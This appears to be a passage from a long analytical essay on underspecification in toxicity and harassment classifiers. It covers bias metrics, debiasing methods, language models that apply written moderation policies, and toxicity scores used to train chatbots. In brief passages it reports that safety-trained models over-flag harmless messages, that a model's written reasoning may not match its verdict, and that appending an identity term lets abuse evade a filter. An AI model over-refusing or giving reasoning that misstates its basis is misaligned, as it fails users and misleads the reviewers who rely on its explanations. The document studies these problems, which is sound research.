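Error rates depend on the threshold a site chooses. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that do not. One of them compares toxic comments that lack an identity term with harmless comments that contain it:

BPSN AUC = P(s(toxic, without the term) > s(harmless, with the term))

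Here, s is the classifier's score, P is the probability for a randomly chosen pair, and BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative". Suppose that three toxic comments without the word "gay" score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two harmless comments that contain it score 0.8 and 0.3. The toxic comment has the higher score in four of the six pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.67. Any threshold that flags all three toxic comments will also flag the harmless one at 0.8.

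BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that contain the term with harmless comments that lack it. It is low when a classifier underrates abuse of a group. Subgroup AUC uses only comments that contain the term.

On 77,000 sentences made from templates, the first version of Perspective's toxicity model had a BPSN AUC of 0.57 for "gay" and 0.43 for "homosexual". A harmless sentence with "homosexual" therefore scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Subgroup AUC was 0.98 for both words, so the model could distinguish toxic from harmless sentences that contained them, but it scored both kinds too high. After Jigsaw added harmless training examples, a later version had a BPSN AUC of 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual".

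Another measure shows that the correction did not remove the fault. When Borkan and colleagues compared pairs of harmless sentences, those containing "gay" scored higher than the others in about 98% of pairs before the correction and 97% after it. The correction did make the difference in scores smaller, so harmless sentences containing "gay" scored above toxic ones less often.

Measures of bias can also be flawed. According to *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), an earlier measure, pinned AUC, was unreliable unless the same share of comments about each group was toxic. In Borkan and colleagues' collection of real comments, 28% of those about homosexual people were toxic, compared with 14% of those about women.

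Many researchers publish no thorough test of this kind. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. These figures cover published research, so they don't show how often companies test the systems they use.

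### Adding and reweighting examples

Once a test reveals an unintended signal, the most direct correction is to add the missing examples. In the toy case, no training comment contained only an insult (A) or only an identity term (B). Adding harmless comments that contain only an identity term eliminates the rules "B" and "A or B". Adding harassing comments that contain only an insult then eliminates "A and B".

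The benefit of adding examples may not extend to other kinds of comments. Borkan and colleagues found that Perspective's performance on real comments improved mainly for short comments, which made up most of the new examples. It did not improve for comments about Black or Asian people, and Jigsaw had added no examples for these groups.

Reweighting makes existing examples from small groups count for more. Surana gave each comment a weight of N/(G × n), where N is the number of comments, G the number of groups and n the size of the comment's group. In a collection of 1,000 comments divided into four groups, a comment from a group of ten would have a weight of 25. This method adds a list of groups and the decision that they matter equally. It can't help when a group is empty, as in the toy case, because there are no examples to reweight.

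Reweighting raised BPSN AUC from 0.80 to 0.92 for comments about gay and lesbian people and from 0.78 to 0.88 for comments about white people. But BNSP AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for comments about white people. The classifier became less likely to rank harmless comments about white people too high for toxicity, but more likely to rank toxic ones too low.

Developers can also create counterfactual pairs by replacing the identity term in a training comment and keeping the label. They can add these pairs to the training data or penalize the model for scoring the original x and the altered version x′ differently, with a term such as (s(x) − s(x′))². Both methods add the assumption that the replacement doesn't change the correct label. This assumption is safe for "I am a gay man" but not for the remark about belonging in a zoo, where the correct label depends on the group.

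### Penalties on chosen words

A developer can also penalise the use of particular words during training. In the toy model, the two weights had to satisfy w_A + w_B = 1, and minimising w_A² + w_B² made them 0.5 each. If training instead minimises w_A² + 9w_B², the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and with a threshold of 0.5 the model now follows rule A. The heavier penalty on w_B adds new information to training, namely the developer's judgement that the identity term should not count as evidence.

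Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried a related method on a large language model. They first trained a simple model whose only input was how often each tweet contained words from a list, such as swear words. They then trained the main model together with it, so that learning what the simple model already predicted did less to reduce the training error. Finally, they discarded the simple model.

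When the list contained swear words, the false positive rate on tweets with swearing fell from 64.7% to 43.7%. But the rate on tweets with inoffensive identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, and overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. The model may have relied more on identity terms because it could rely less on swearing. A developer who tested only the penalised words would have missed this side effect.

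A correction can also reverse an unintended signal. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, examined a BERT model whose developers had trained it not to treat identity terms as evidence of toxicity. They replaced its last layer with one that used only a few features, so they could see which words mattered most. Identity terms made up 43% of the words displayed for features that indicated a harmless comment.

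The researchers then added "christianity" to the end of sentences that the model had correctly called toxic. The simplified model now classified 74.4% of them as harmless, and the original "debiased" model 62.2%. In the three published examples, the scores fell from only 0.51 or 0.52 to just below the threshold of 0.5, so the effect on more obvious abuse may be smaller. Even so, a harasser could evade such a filter by adding an irrelevant word. Lowering the score of every comment with an identity term raises BPSN AUC, so that measure would not reveal the problem, but BNSP AUC would fall.

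### Relabelling

If annotators have mislabelled the comments, giving those comments more weight makes the problem worse, so the developer needs new labels. Zhou and colleagues tried relabelling tweets in African American English that annotators had labelled without context. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite the tweets in the dialect more common among white Americans. If a tweet was labelled "toxic" but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label. They changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on these tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

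A model trained on the new labels had a false positive rate of 12.7% on tweets in African American English, compared with 16.8% for the original model. The best automated method, which trained only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, reached 13.7%. Relabelling had a clearer advantage on tweets by people who had stated their race. The original model flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a gap of 5.4 points. Relabelling reduced the gap to 3.7 points, while the same automated method reduced it only to 5.3.

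Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling works better than trying to remove bias from a model trained on biased labels. Their experiment supports this for one dialect and one dataset, but it did not test relabelling for swear words or identity terms. The false positive rates also depend on test labels that probably had the same bias as the training labels. The researchers warn against using GPT-3's translations in practice and recommend annotators who speak the dialect or know it well.

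### Training several models that disagree

The corrections described so far mostly require a developer to know what is wrong. Another approach is to train several models that fit the labels but use different features, and then choose between them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, do this by comparing the models' gradients, which describe how much each score changes when each part of the input changes. For two models with gradients g₁ and g₂, training adds the penalty

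cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)² / (|g₁|² |g₂|²)

In the toy case, a model's gradient is its pair of weights. If two models both have weights (0.5, 0.5), the penalty is 1. If one has weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the penalty is 0, so training pushes the two models towards rules A and B. These rules disagree only about comments that contain an insult or an identity term but not both, so a moderator can eliminate one of the rules by labeling one such comment.

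The penalty alone is not enough for complex inputs, because models can satisfy it by relying on different meaningless details, such as single pixels. So Teney and colleagues also use unlabelled data to restrict the models to the kinds of variation found in realistic inputs. They tested the method on pictures made of four tiles, each of which was enough to predict the label. Ordinary training produced a model that used only the easiest tile. When they trained eight models together, the best model for each tile averaged 76% accuracy across the four tiles, or 85% after further training.

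They chose the best models by looking at the test results, which a developer could not do in practice. In a second experiment, with medical images from a new hospital, labelling 1% of the new images would have been enough to choose almost as well. These labels provide the information that the training data lacked. Lee, Yao and Finn proposed a similar method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). It trains models to agree on the labelled data and disagree on unlabelled data from the setting where developers will use the system, then uses a few labels from that setting to choose one.

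Teney and colleagues tested their method only on tasks that involve images, so their results don't show how well it would find different rules for harassment. The method also cannot correct a structural failure, because a search for well-fitting rules will reject the right rule if the labels are wrong.

### Leaving uncertain comments to people

A site can also have the classifier abstain on comments where its confidence is low and send them to moderators. Surana measured confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the classifier's score between 0 and 1, and had the classifier decide only the comments with the highest confidence. Moderators supply the new information in this approach, since they can look at the conversation and apply the site's rules.

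Surana's standard model misclassified 5.35% of all comments. When it classified only the 70% on which it was most confident and abstained on the rest, its error rate fell to 0.75%. The benefit was smaller for some groups. Without abstention, the error rate for comments about white people was 20 percentage points higher than for comments that mentioned no group, and with abstention it was still 11 points higher. The model was often confident but wrong about these comments, including factual ones such as "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks."

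Reweighting had made this problem worse in one respect. None of the harmless comments about gay and lesbian people scored above 0.99 with the standard model, while 4.3% did with the reweighted model. That is fewer than six comments, since the test set had only 129 in this group. But a site that deleted comments with very high scores without human review would delete these harmless ones.

Surana also tested a robust training method called Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss. It improved BPSN AUC for every group, but the model's confidence became such a poor guide to its accuracy that the error rate rose as the model abstained more often. These results come from one small model in a single-author preprint, so they may not hold for larger systems. They are still a good reason to test the whole procedure, including abstention, after changing how a model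 is trained.

### What passing the tests establishes

Word penalties, counterfactual pairs and reweighting by group can only remove a signal that someone has already named. Filtering the data or training several models can reduce reliance on a signal nobody has noticed, but someone still has to recognise which of the resulting models is better. Teney and colleagues stress that held-out accuracy cannot show which one is better without further assumptions.

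Passing a test suite doesn't prove that a model has learned the right rule either. In the prime number example, the rule "not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7" correctly excludes 49 but wrongly counts 121 (11 × 11) as prime. Röttger and colleagues likewise say that a good result on HateCheck shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness. If developers train on the test sentences, even that conclusion becomes doubtful, because the model may have learned only those sentences and others like them.

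*Web(er) of Hate* (2025) argues that a complete breakdown of hate speech into its components might not exist. If so, a complete list of tests may also be impossible, and passing all the available tests would reduce the pipeline's underspecification without eliminating it.

Incomplete tests can still rule out bad models. In the toy case, the four rules made between 0 and 30 errors on the 100 later comments. A single test requiring that a harmless comment with only an identity term not be flagged eliminates the two worst rules. The remaining two made 0 and 10 errors, so the test reduces the maximum number of errors from 30 to 10, even though it doesn't identify the right rule.

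Developers can also limit the harm from signals they haven't thought of by checking the classifier's decisions on a random sample of the comments a site receives. If it makes no mistakes on 3,000 random comments, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar comments is below 0.1%. But if a signal causes errors on only one comment in 10,000, the sample will probably include none of those errors, even if most of them affect the same small group. Targeted tests are better at finding such errors, so a site needs both kinds of test.

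Both methods require an agreed label for each comment. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of their test suite after one of their interviewees called it "a value judgment thing". The remark about the grown-ups could not go into a test suite either until someone had settled its label.

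## Written policies applied by language models

A site could decide how to treat the remark about the grown-ups by writing a rule that covers it. With an ordinary classifier, the rule would have no effect until annotators had used it to label many comments and developers had trained a new classifier on those labels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common. A policy-reading model is a language model that receives a written policy with each message and classifies the message as breaking the policy or not. A site that uses one can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

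### How developers train policy-reading models

Meta took an early step in this direction in December 2023 with the first version of Llama Guard, trained on Meta's own list of safety risks. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports that it outperformed every other system tested on ToxicChat, a public set of requests to a chatbot, and that developers could adapt it to other policies by putting examples in the prompt or training it further. Sources disagree about how far a site can replace Meta's definitions. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* describes the Llama Guard family as able to take a new policy in the prompt, while OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* groups it with models that have built-in definitions of "unsafe".

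OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes that anyone can download. It takes a policy and a message, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. It is based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the correct judgements of human experts. Human judgements therefore still shape the system, but it learns from them how to apply policies in general instead of what one policy means.

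Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained CoPE, a smaller model that returns only a 0 or a 1, on messages paired with contradictory policies. For each of seven kinds of harm, including harassment, they wrote one moderate policy and four others that ranged from permissive to strict. For some of these harms, they also wrote versions that differed in a single detail, such as whether a hate speech policy protected a particular group. The same message could therefore be a violation in one training example and acceptable in another.

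Suppose a message breaks three of the five policies. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict all five times, so it can be right at most three times. Only a model that uses the policy can be right every time. Including such messages would correspond to adding the missing combinations in the toy case of insults and identity terms. But a death threat might break all five policies, and a model that flags it without using the policy will also be right every time. Chakrabarti and colleagues claim that a model can be accurate on their data only by strictly adhering to the policy, but this is true only for messages that break some policies and not others.

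### The accuracy that developers report

In Chakrabarti and colleagues' tests, CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, on every kind of harm. For hate speech, CoPE's F1 was 91% and GPT-4o's was 87%. CoPE's F1 was lowest for harassment, at 73%. The last two columns of the table convert the published precision and recall into message counts for every 100 messages with a reference label of harassment.

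| Model | Precision | Recall | Harassing messages found | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 69% | 78% | 78 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 17% | 17 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 35% | 87% | 87 | 162 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 49% | 55% | 55 | 57 |

The same team wrote the policies, trained CoPE and produced the harassment labels, so the test measures how closely each model reproduced that team's interpretation of the policies. On Ethos, a public hate speech dataset, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84%.

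OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on a test that supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. These figures can therefore be much lower than the accuracy under each policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were ten, and errors under each were independent, an accuracy of about 93% per policy would produce 46.3%. The larger model scored only 32.5% before OpenAI trained it to apply policies. As an outside check, *PAM* (2025), which presents a competing filter, gives the smaller model an average score of 0.81 on seven benchmarks.

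OpenAI acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy. Reasoning about every message is also slow and expensive, so the company first uses small, fast classifiers to select which messages to examine. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe et al., 2026), a survey by Google researchers, similarly describes language models as specialized tools for sarcasm and other grey areas that smaller models handle badly. In such a system, the policy applies only to messages that the first classifier forwards. If that classifier forwards 90% of the harassing messages and the policy-reading model catches 80% of those, the system catches 72%, and even a perfect policy could not raise this above 90%. The first classifier can also rely on any of the unintended signals described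 earlier.

### The case for policies instead of labels

Dave Willner, who co-founded the company that sells CoPE, has worked in content moderation for nearly two decades. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026), he argues that the hardest part was always policy interpretation, or turning a nuanced human judgement into something a machine can apply consistently, rather than the number of messages. Companies used to accept rough approximations and hire reviewers to catch the mistakes. Whenever a policy changed, people had to relabel the data, which could take months.

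As an example, Willner describes taking about an hour to build a filter for requests that an AI system undress real people in photographs. The filter handles single-word commands, euphemisms and hypothetical questions, and ignores requests for new pictures of fictional characters. Willner had tried it only on examples from X and expected it to be somewhat less accurate elsewhere, but he points out that an operator could correct its faults by revising the policy.

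Willner has a commercial interest, but earlier evidence supports part of his argument. Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed much more when they had detailed guidelines, so a written text can convey a fairly precise standard. The new method also prevents mismatches like the one between Jigsaw's published definition and its annotation scheme, because a site can publish the same text it gives the model. Users can then object to the wording.

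Willner acknowledges that the bottleneck is now drafting clear instructions, and that a standard such as "this feels creepy" may be too subjective for a machine. OpenAI has met the same difficulty. In March 2026 it released ready-made policies on risks to teenagers, and its guide, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), calls defining such policies one of the biggest challenges for developers.

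### One policy and three messages

Suppose that an online encyclopedia gives a model this policy: "Flag any message that demeans another editor. Do not flag criticism of an edit or jokes between friends." The model then receives three messages:

- "Great edit, genius. Maybe leave this article to the grown-ups."
- "You donkey, you've broken the table again," from an editor who has swapped such remarks with the recipient for years, though they have never met.
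- "Whoever wrote this paragraph has never opened a book."

The first message criticises an edit and belittles the person who made it, and the policy does not specify which matters more. The second is acceptable if the two editors are friends, but the policy does not define friendship. The third does not name the author it refers to, but anyone can identify them from the page's history. It could be an exaggerated complaint about the paragraph or an insult to that author.

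The policy leaves three questions open, each with two possible answers, so it is consistent with 2³ = 8 combinations of verdicts. A model still has to return one combination, and different models can return different ones, much as four different rules fitted the same labelled comments in the toy case.

The site's moderators decide to flag the first message and leave the second alone. They add a clause: "Calling someone stupid or childish demeans them, even as a joke." The clause covers the first message, as they intended. But "donkey" is also a joking way to call someone stupid, so the clause counts against the second message too, which the exception for friends was supposed to protect. The moderators could give the exception priority, but they would then have to decide whether a bully who has teased someone for years also counts as a friend.

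For such problems, OpenAI's guide sensibly recommends defining key terms, stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict, avoiding words like "generally", and including four to six short examples close to the boundary. It also recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person. Following this advice, the moderators could add all three messages to the policy as examples and get the verdicts they want on those messages.

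But a policy can't grow indefinitely. The guide suggests that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the model can produce reasonable results with about 10,000. The leaked guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages, or about 200,000 tokens at 500 words a page, so a site would have to leave out most of them or divide them among many separate checks. Even the full guidelines would not cover everything, because new cases will arise that their writers did not foresee, as Waismann's idea of open texture implies.

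### A broad definition with narrow instructions

Instructions can change a definition without replacing it, as one study illustrates. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) uses 80,053 Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents, some of whom had risk factors for suicide. It defines online harassment as "interpersonal aggression or offensive behavior(s)" communicated electronically. Two annotators judged each of 14,604 messages after reading the ten messages before it.

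The two annotators gave the same answer 97.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.112. Nearly all the agreement was about harmless messages. If both annotators flagged about the same number of messages, the published figures imply that they agreed on roughly 30 cases of harassment and disagreed on about 410. A third annotator settled the disagreements and therefore decided the label for most of the messages that anyone had flagged.

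The researchers then removed the adolescents' own messages and three others used as examples in the prompts. This left 7,525 messages, 40 of them labelled as harassment. They used Llama 4 Scout, a language model from Meta, to classify each message, giving it the 50 preceding messages as context. If it answered "yes", they gave it that answer in a second request and told it to decide again, more cautiously.

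Both prompts repeated the broad definition, then restricted it by excluding all passive-aggressive messages and forbidding the model to use the word "imply" in its reasoning. The second prompt also instructed the model not to "overthink" tone or whether a message might be sarcastic or manipulative. It stated that harassment is rare in ordinary conversation and instructed the model to answer "yes" only if it was "absolutely sure".

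The remark about the grown-ups could easily count as offensive behaviour under the definition alone, but probably not under the full prompts, because its hostility is sarcastic and a reader has to infer it. The system therefore applied a narrower construct than the definition at the top of the prompt, closer to "openly hostile words aimed at someone".

Lu and colleagues used these restrictions because a single request had flagged 156 harmless messages. The second request reduced this to 109. They had also warned the human annotators against over-interpreting slang and ambiguous language. The table compares the final system with two older approaches on the same messages.

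| System | Harassing messages found (of 40) | Harmless messages flagged (of 7,485) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, two requests | 24 | 109 | 0.28 |
| Vote among 30 classifiers | 16 | 82 | 0.23 |
| Toxic-BERT | 13 | 135 | 0.14 |

The language model did best, though with only 40 cases the differences are uncertain. Its advantage may also be overstated, because the researchers revised the prompts dozens of times based on results from the same labelled messages they used for the final evaluation. The model's accuracy was 98.3%, lower than the 99.5% a program would achieve by never flagging anything.

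The missed cases included "The entirety of her pictures are really hideous", a paraphrase of a real message. Lu and colleagues suggest that the cautious second request helped cause the model to miss harassment that was indirect or had no explicit target. Yet the prompts also included a rule that harmful words aimed at someone are definitely harassment, which seems to cover this message. Evidently, either the restrictions affected the model's answer more than this rule did, or the model did not classify the woman as a target.

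The demand for certainty also fits badly with the purpose of the system, which was to offer support to victims. Lu and colleagues considered a missed case potentially worse than a false alarm. If a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm, a system that minimises the expected harm should flag a message whenever the probability p that it is harassment satisfies

p > 1 / (1 + r)

For r = 4, the threshold is 0.2. "Absolutely sure" suggests a threshold close to 1, but only 24 of the 133 messages that the system flagged (18%) were labeled as harassment. The phrase evidently made the model more cautious, but the threshold was still far from the one the phrase literally implies.

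### Policies and a model's own idea of harm

A model needs some of its own knowledge to apply a policy, since no short text can explain what "demean" means or why "donkey" is an insult. This becomes a problem when the model's idea of harm overrides the policy or fills a gap in it differently than the site would. Willner reports that even the most advanced general models tend to give verdicts consistent with their own safety training.

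The CoPE tests partly support this. In the harassment test, Llama 3.1 flagged about 249 messages for every 100 harassing ones, while GPT-4o flagged 17. If both judged the same messages under the same policies, as Chakrabarti and colleagues intended, they disagreed on at least 230 messages for every 100 harassing ones. The researchers had already revised these policies to make them unambiguous, but that was not enough to make the models agree. Llama 3.1 flagged too many messages in every category. GPT-4o flagged too few for harassment but too many for toxicity, where its precision was 64%, which suggests that whether a model over-flags or under-flags can depend on the subject.

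Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang that found similar tendencies in older models. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few messages abusive, while Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many. Zhang attributed the under-labelling to training data made up mostly of non-abusive examples, and the over-labelling to safety training that rewards caution. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts, which is consistent with the error coming from the model rather than the instructions.

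Newer models may differ less, since the four that Wang and Song tested had similarly high accuracy. But clearly hateful or harmless statements are a poor test of whether a model follows a policy, because it can judge them correctly without one. A better test would give the model the same borderline message under a strict policy and a permissive one, and check whether its judgment changes.

A model's written reasoning does not prove which policy it applied either. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given. *ConsisGuard* (2026) reports that a model detected harmful requests to chatbots better after training intended to keep its verdicts consistent with its reasoning about the policy. The improvement suggests that verdicts and reasoning do not always match without such training.

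Verdicts can also change when only the wording of a policy changes. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite Palla and colleagues (2025), who argue that small differences in phrasing make the results inconsistent. Chakrabarti and colleagues used this inconsistency to find unclear rules. They asked the language model Claude 3 Opus to reword each policy as much as possible without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that uses GPT-4, then labelled the same messages under both versions. People examined the messages that received different verdicts, revised the policy and repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

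With an F1 of 0.9, if each version flags 100 messages, they share 90, and each flags 10 that the other does not. The verdict depends on the wording for 20 (18%) of the 110 messages that either version flags. Drafts that needed another round of revision would have done worse.

Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the 0.9 standard as agreement among people, but the procedure compares one AI system's verdicts under two wordings of a policy. The system could give the same verdicts under both wordings of a vague policy by relying on its own concept of harm each time. Agreement is therefore good evidence that the wording makes little difference, but weaker evidence that the policy is clear.

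To make its policies precise enough, CoPE also left out criteria that require a model to infer what an author intended or whether a claim is true. Its results therefore don't show how well such models would apply a harassment policy that depends on malice, or how well they would distinguish a campaign of false accusations from honest reporting.

### Who decides the remaining cases

Chakrabarti and colleagues write that on large platforms, policy specialists can examine only a tiny fraction of cases, and frontline reviewers mostly have to follow the rules without discretion. A model that applies a written policy gives the specialists more direct control, because they can test a new clause on past messages before adopting it. But when the policy doesn't settle a case, the model's developer also influences the verdict. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report by the civil society organisation ECNL,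 points out that most platforms adapt existing language models, so choices made in training one model affect moderation on many sites. Two communities using the same model could write different policies and still receive the same verdicts on cases that both policies leave open.

Recipients could have more influence if the prompt included information about them. Kath and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Yao in which GPT-3.5 received psychological traits of the person reading a message. With this information, the model's F1 rose by 1.5% to 4.4%, and it identified more messages as harmful to vulnerable people. It was also less stable. When a profane message came with traits associated with neutral interpretations, the verdict flipped in up to 9% of cases. A site using this approach would also have to collect sensitive information about its users.

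Human reviewers and appeals can also settle open cases. Kath and colleagues recommend using language models to summarise long threads for reviewers and draft explanations for users, leaving the judgement to people. According to Help Net Security's summary of the survey, moderators accept incorrect explanations more often when the text is fluent, and an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. To reduce the risk of misleading reviewers, a site could have them judge the message before they read the model's reasoning. It could then add the settled cases to the policy as examples. Appeals will mostly reveal wrongful removals, however, because the target of a missed insult has no removal to appeal and must report the message instead.

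The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took public comments in 2026 on the use of language models in moderation. CyberWell, a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which gives the example of an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz with the caption "- 6 million" and a picture of a juice box, a pun on "Jews". A policy against celebrating the Holocaust already covers the video, but a model has to recognise the pun to apply it. A model with too little background knowledge can therefore fail even when the policy is clear. CyberWell asks for human oversight to support such systems.

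In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board expresses concern about language models effectively deciding what people may say, without human rights necessarily at the centre. It calls for regular audits of the models' performance, human involvement in retraining them, and independent oversight whether people or machines moderate. Auditors could check the model's decision on a death threat fairly easily, but they would first have to agree on the right decision for the remark about the grown-ups.

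## Underspecified judgements as training targets for language models

A moderation classifier's mistakes don't change the comments it judges, but they do affect a language model's output when developers use the classifier's score to train the model or to choose among its replies. The output shifts towards replies that score well, which include both harmless replies and those whose problems the classifier fails to recognise.

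Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested a simple form of such selection. Their program generated ten continuations of a text and returned the one that a toxicity classifier rated least toxic. In an invented example, a chatbot writes four replies to each message, and a program returns the one with the lowest score, breaking ties at random. The score rises by 0.6 for a crude insult and by 0.3 for an identity term, but not for hostility in polite words, such as the remark about the grown-ups.

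| Type of reply | Score | Share of all replies written | Share of replies returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude insult | 0.6 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Harmless mention of a social group | 0.3 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Polite sneer | 0 | 5% | 7.1% |
| Other harmless reply | 0 | 65% | 92.1% |

A harmless mention of a social group is selected only if none of the four replies scores 0 and at least one is such a mention, which has a probability of 0.3⁴ − 0.1⁴, or 0.8%. Selection lowers the average score by 98%, from 0.12 to about 0.002, but lowers the share of hostile replies, including the sneers, by only about half, from 15% to 7.1%. Polite sneers become more common, and the chatbot almost stops mentioning social groups.

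An ordinary test of the classifier could have missed the problem. A harmless mention of a social group scores only 0.3, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would never flag it. But the program chooses a reply by comparing scores, so even a small penalty can determine which reply it returns. If the developers then train the chatbot on the returned replies, it will write fewer harmless mentions and more sneers, and each further round of selection and training will strengthen the effect.

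### How far a learned reward can be trusted

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and then scores new ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) links optimising too hard against such a score to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise its main result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*: as training moves a model further from its starting point, the true reward rises at first, but stalls or falls beyond a certain distance.

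Aouad and colleagues asked how this depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. Let K be the distance the trained model may move (measured by the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions), M the number of comparisons people have made, p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread in the true quality of responses. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true quality is at most

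σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term in the minimum is a limit set by the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about the rest. Training can at most find the best relevant response among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 12%. Increasing K much beyond log(pM) therefore can't raise this limit and risks optimising for the reward model's mistakes.

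The researchers tested the predicted pattern by having a large reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of responses and training smaller reward models on those labels. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But the "true" reward was itself a model's output, so the results don't show how well any of the models matched people's judgement.

The theory also assumes that labels come from the true reward, with at most random errors. Annotators who consistently mistake a dialect for rudeness violate that assumption. More comparisons from the same annotators would make the reward model better at reproducing their mistake.

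### Perspective API as filter and grader

Of the 241 papers in the survey by Hartmann and colleagues, 29 used Perspective API to filter training text for language models and 61 used it to evaluate language models, mostly by scoring their output. Filtering usually means scoring each document and dropping those above a threshold, so the model never trains on a harmless document that receives a high score.

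Hartmann and colleagues argue that this made much of the research circular. Researchers took training labels from Perspective's scores, trained models on them, and then evaluated those models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. A model that shared Perspective's errors would score well because the standard contained the same errors. The paper gives examples of such work but doesn't measure how much the loop amplified any error.

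In a DeepMind study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate the resulting models. They trained language models on web text after removing documents that scored above a chosen threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They then had the models continue prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark and scored the continuations with Perspective. For 44% of the non-toxic prompts, the model trained on unfiltered text produced at least one of 25 continuations that scored above 0.5. Strict filtering reduced this to 17%, and adding two other methods reduced it to 1%.

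Human raters also found the output less toxic, so the improvement was real. But they disagreed with Perspective about most of the remaining high-scoring text. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

Part of this change follows from toxic outputs becoming rarer. Suppose that a grader flags 90% of toxic outputs and 2% of harmless ones. If 20% of a model's outputs are toxic, about 8% of the flags are wrong. If only 1% are toxic, about 69% are wrong, even though the grader's error rates are the same. The rise in false alarms therefore shows that driving the score closer to zero would mostly have meant removing harmless text, including text about gay people, but not that training favoured Perspective's errors.

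Using a second classifier does not necessarily solve the problem. Welbl and colleagues filtered the models' output with a separate BERT classifier to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and grading. However, that classifier was trained on a large collection of comments that Jigsaw had also labelled, so the two tools could easily make the same mistakes.

### What detoxified models lost

Both 2021 studies found that detoxification (attempts to make a model's output less toxic) made models worse at handling text by or about minorities. Welbl and colleagues measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the words that come next. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. It also raised the loss more for tweets in African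 American English than for those in white-aligned English.

Xu and colleagues found larger differences when they applied several methods to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. One method, which used a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generated text, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with identity terms. Stronger settings of another method raised the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on white-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400. Crowd workers also judged the continuations worse when the prompt was in African American English, especially at staying on topic.

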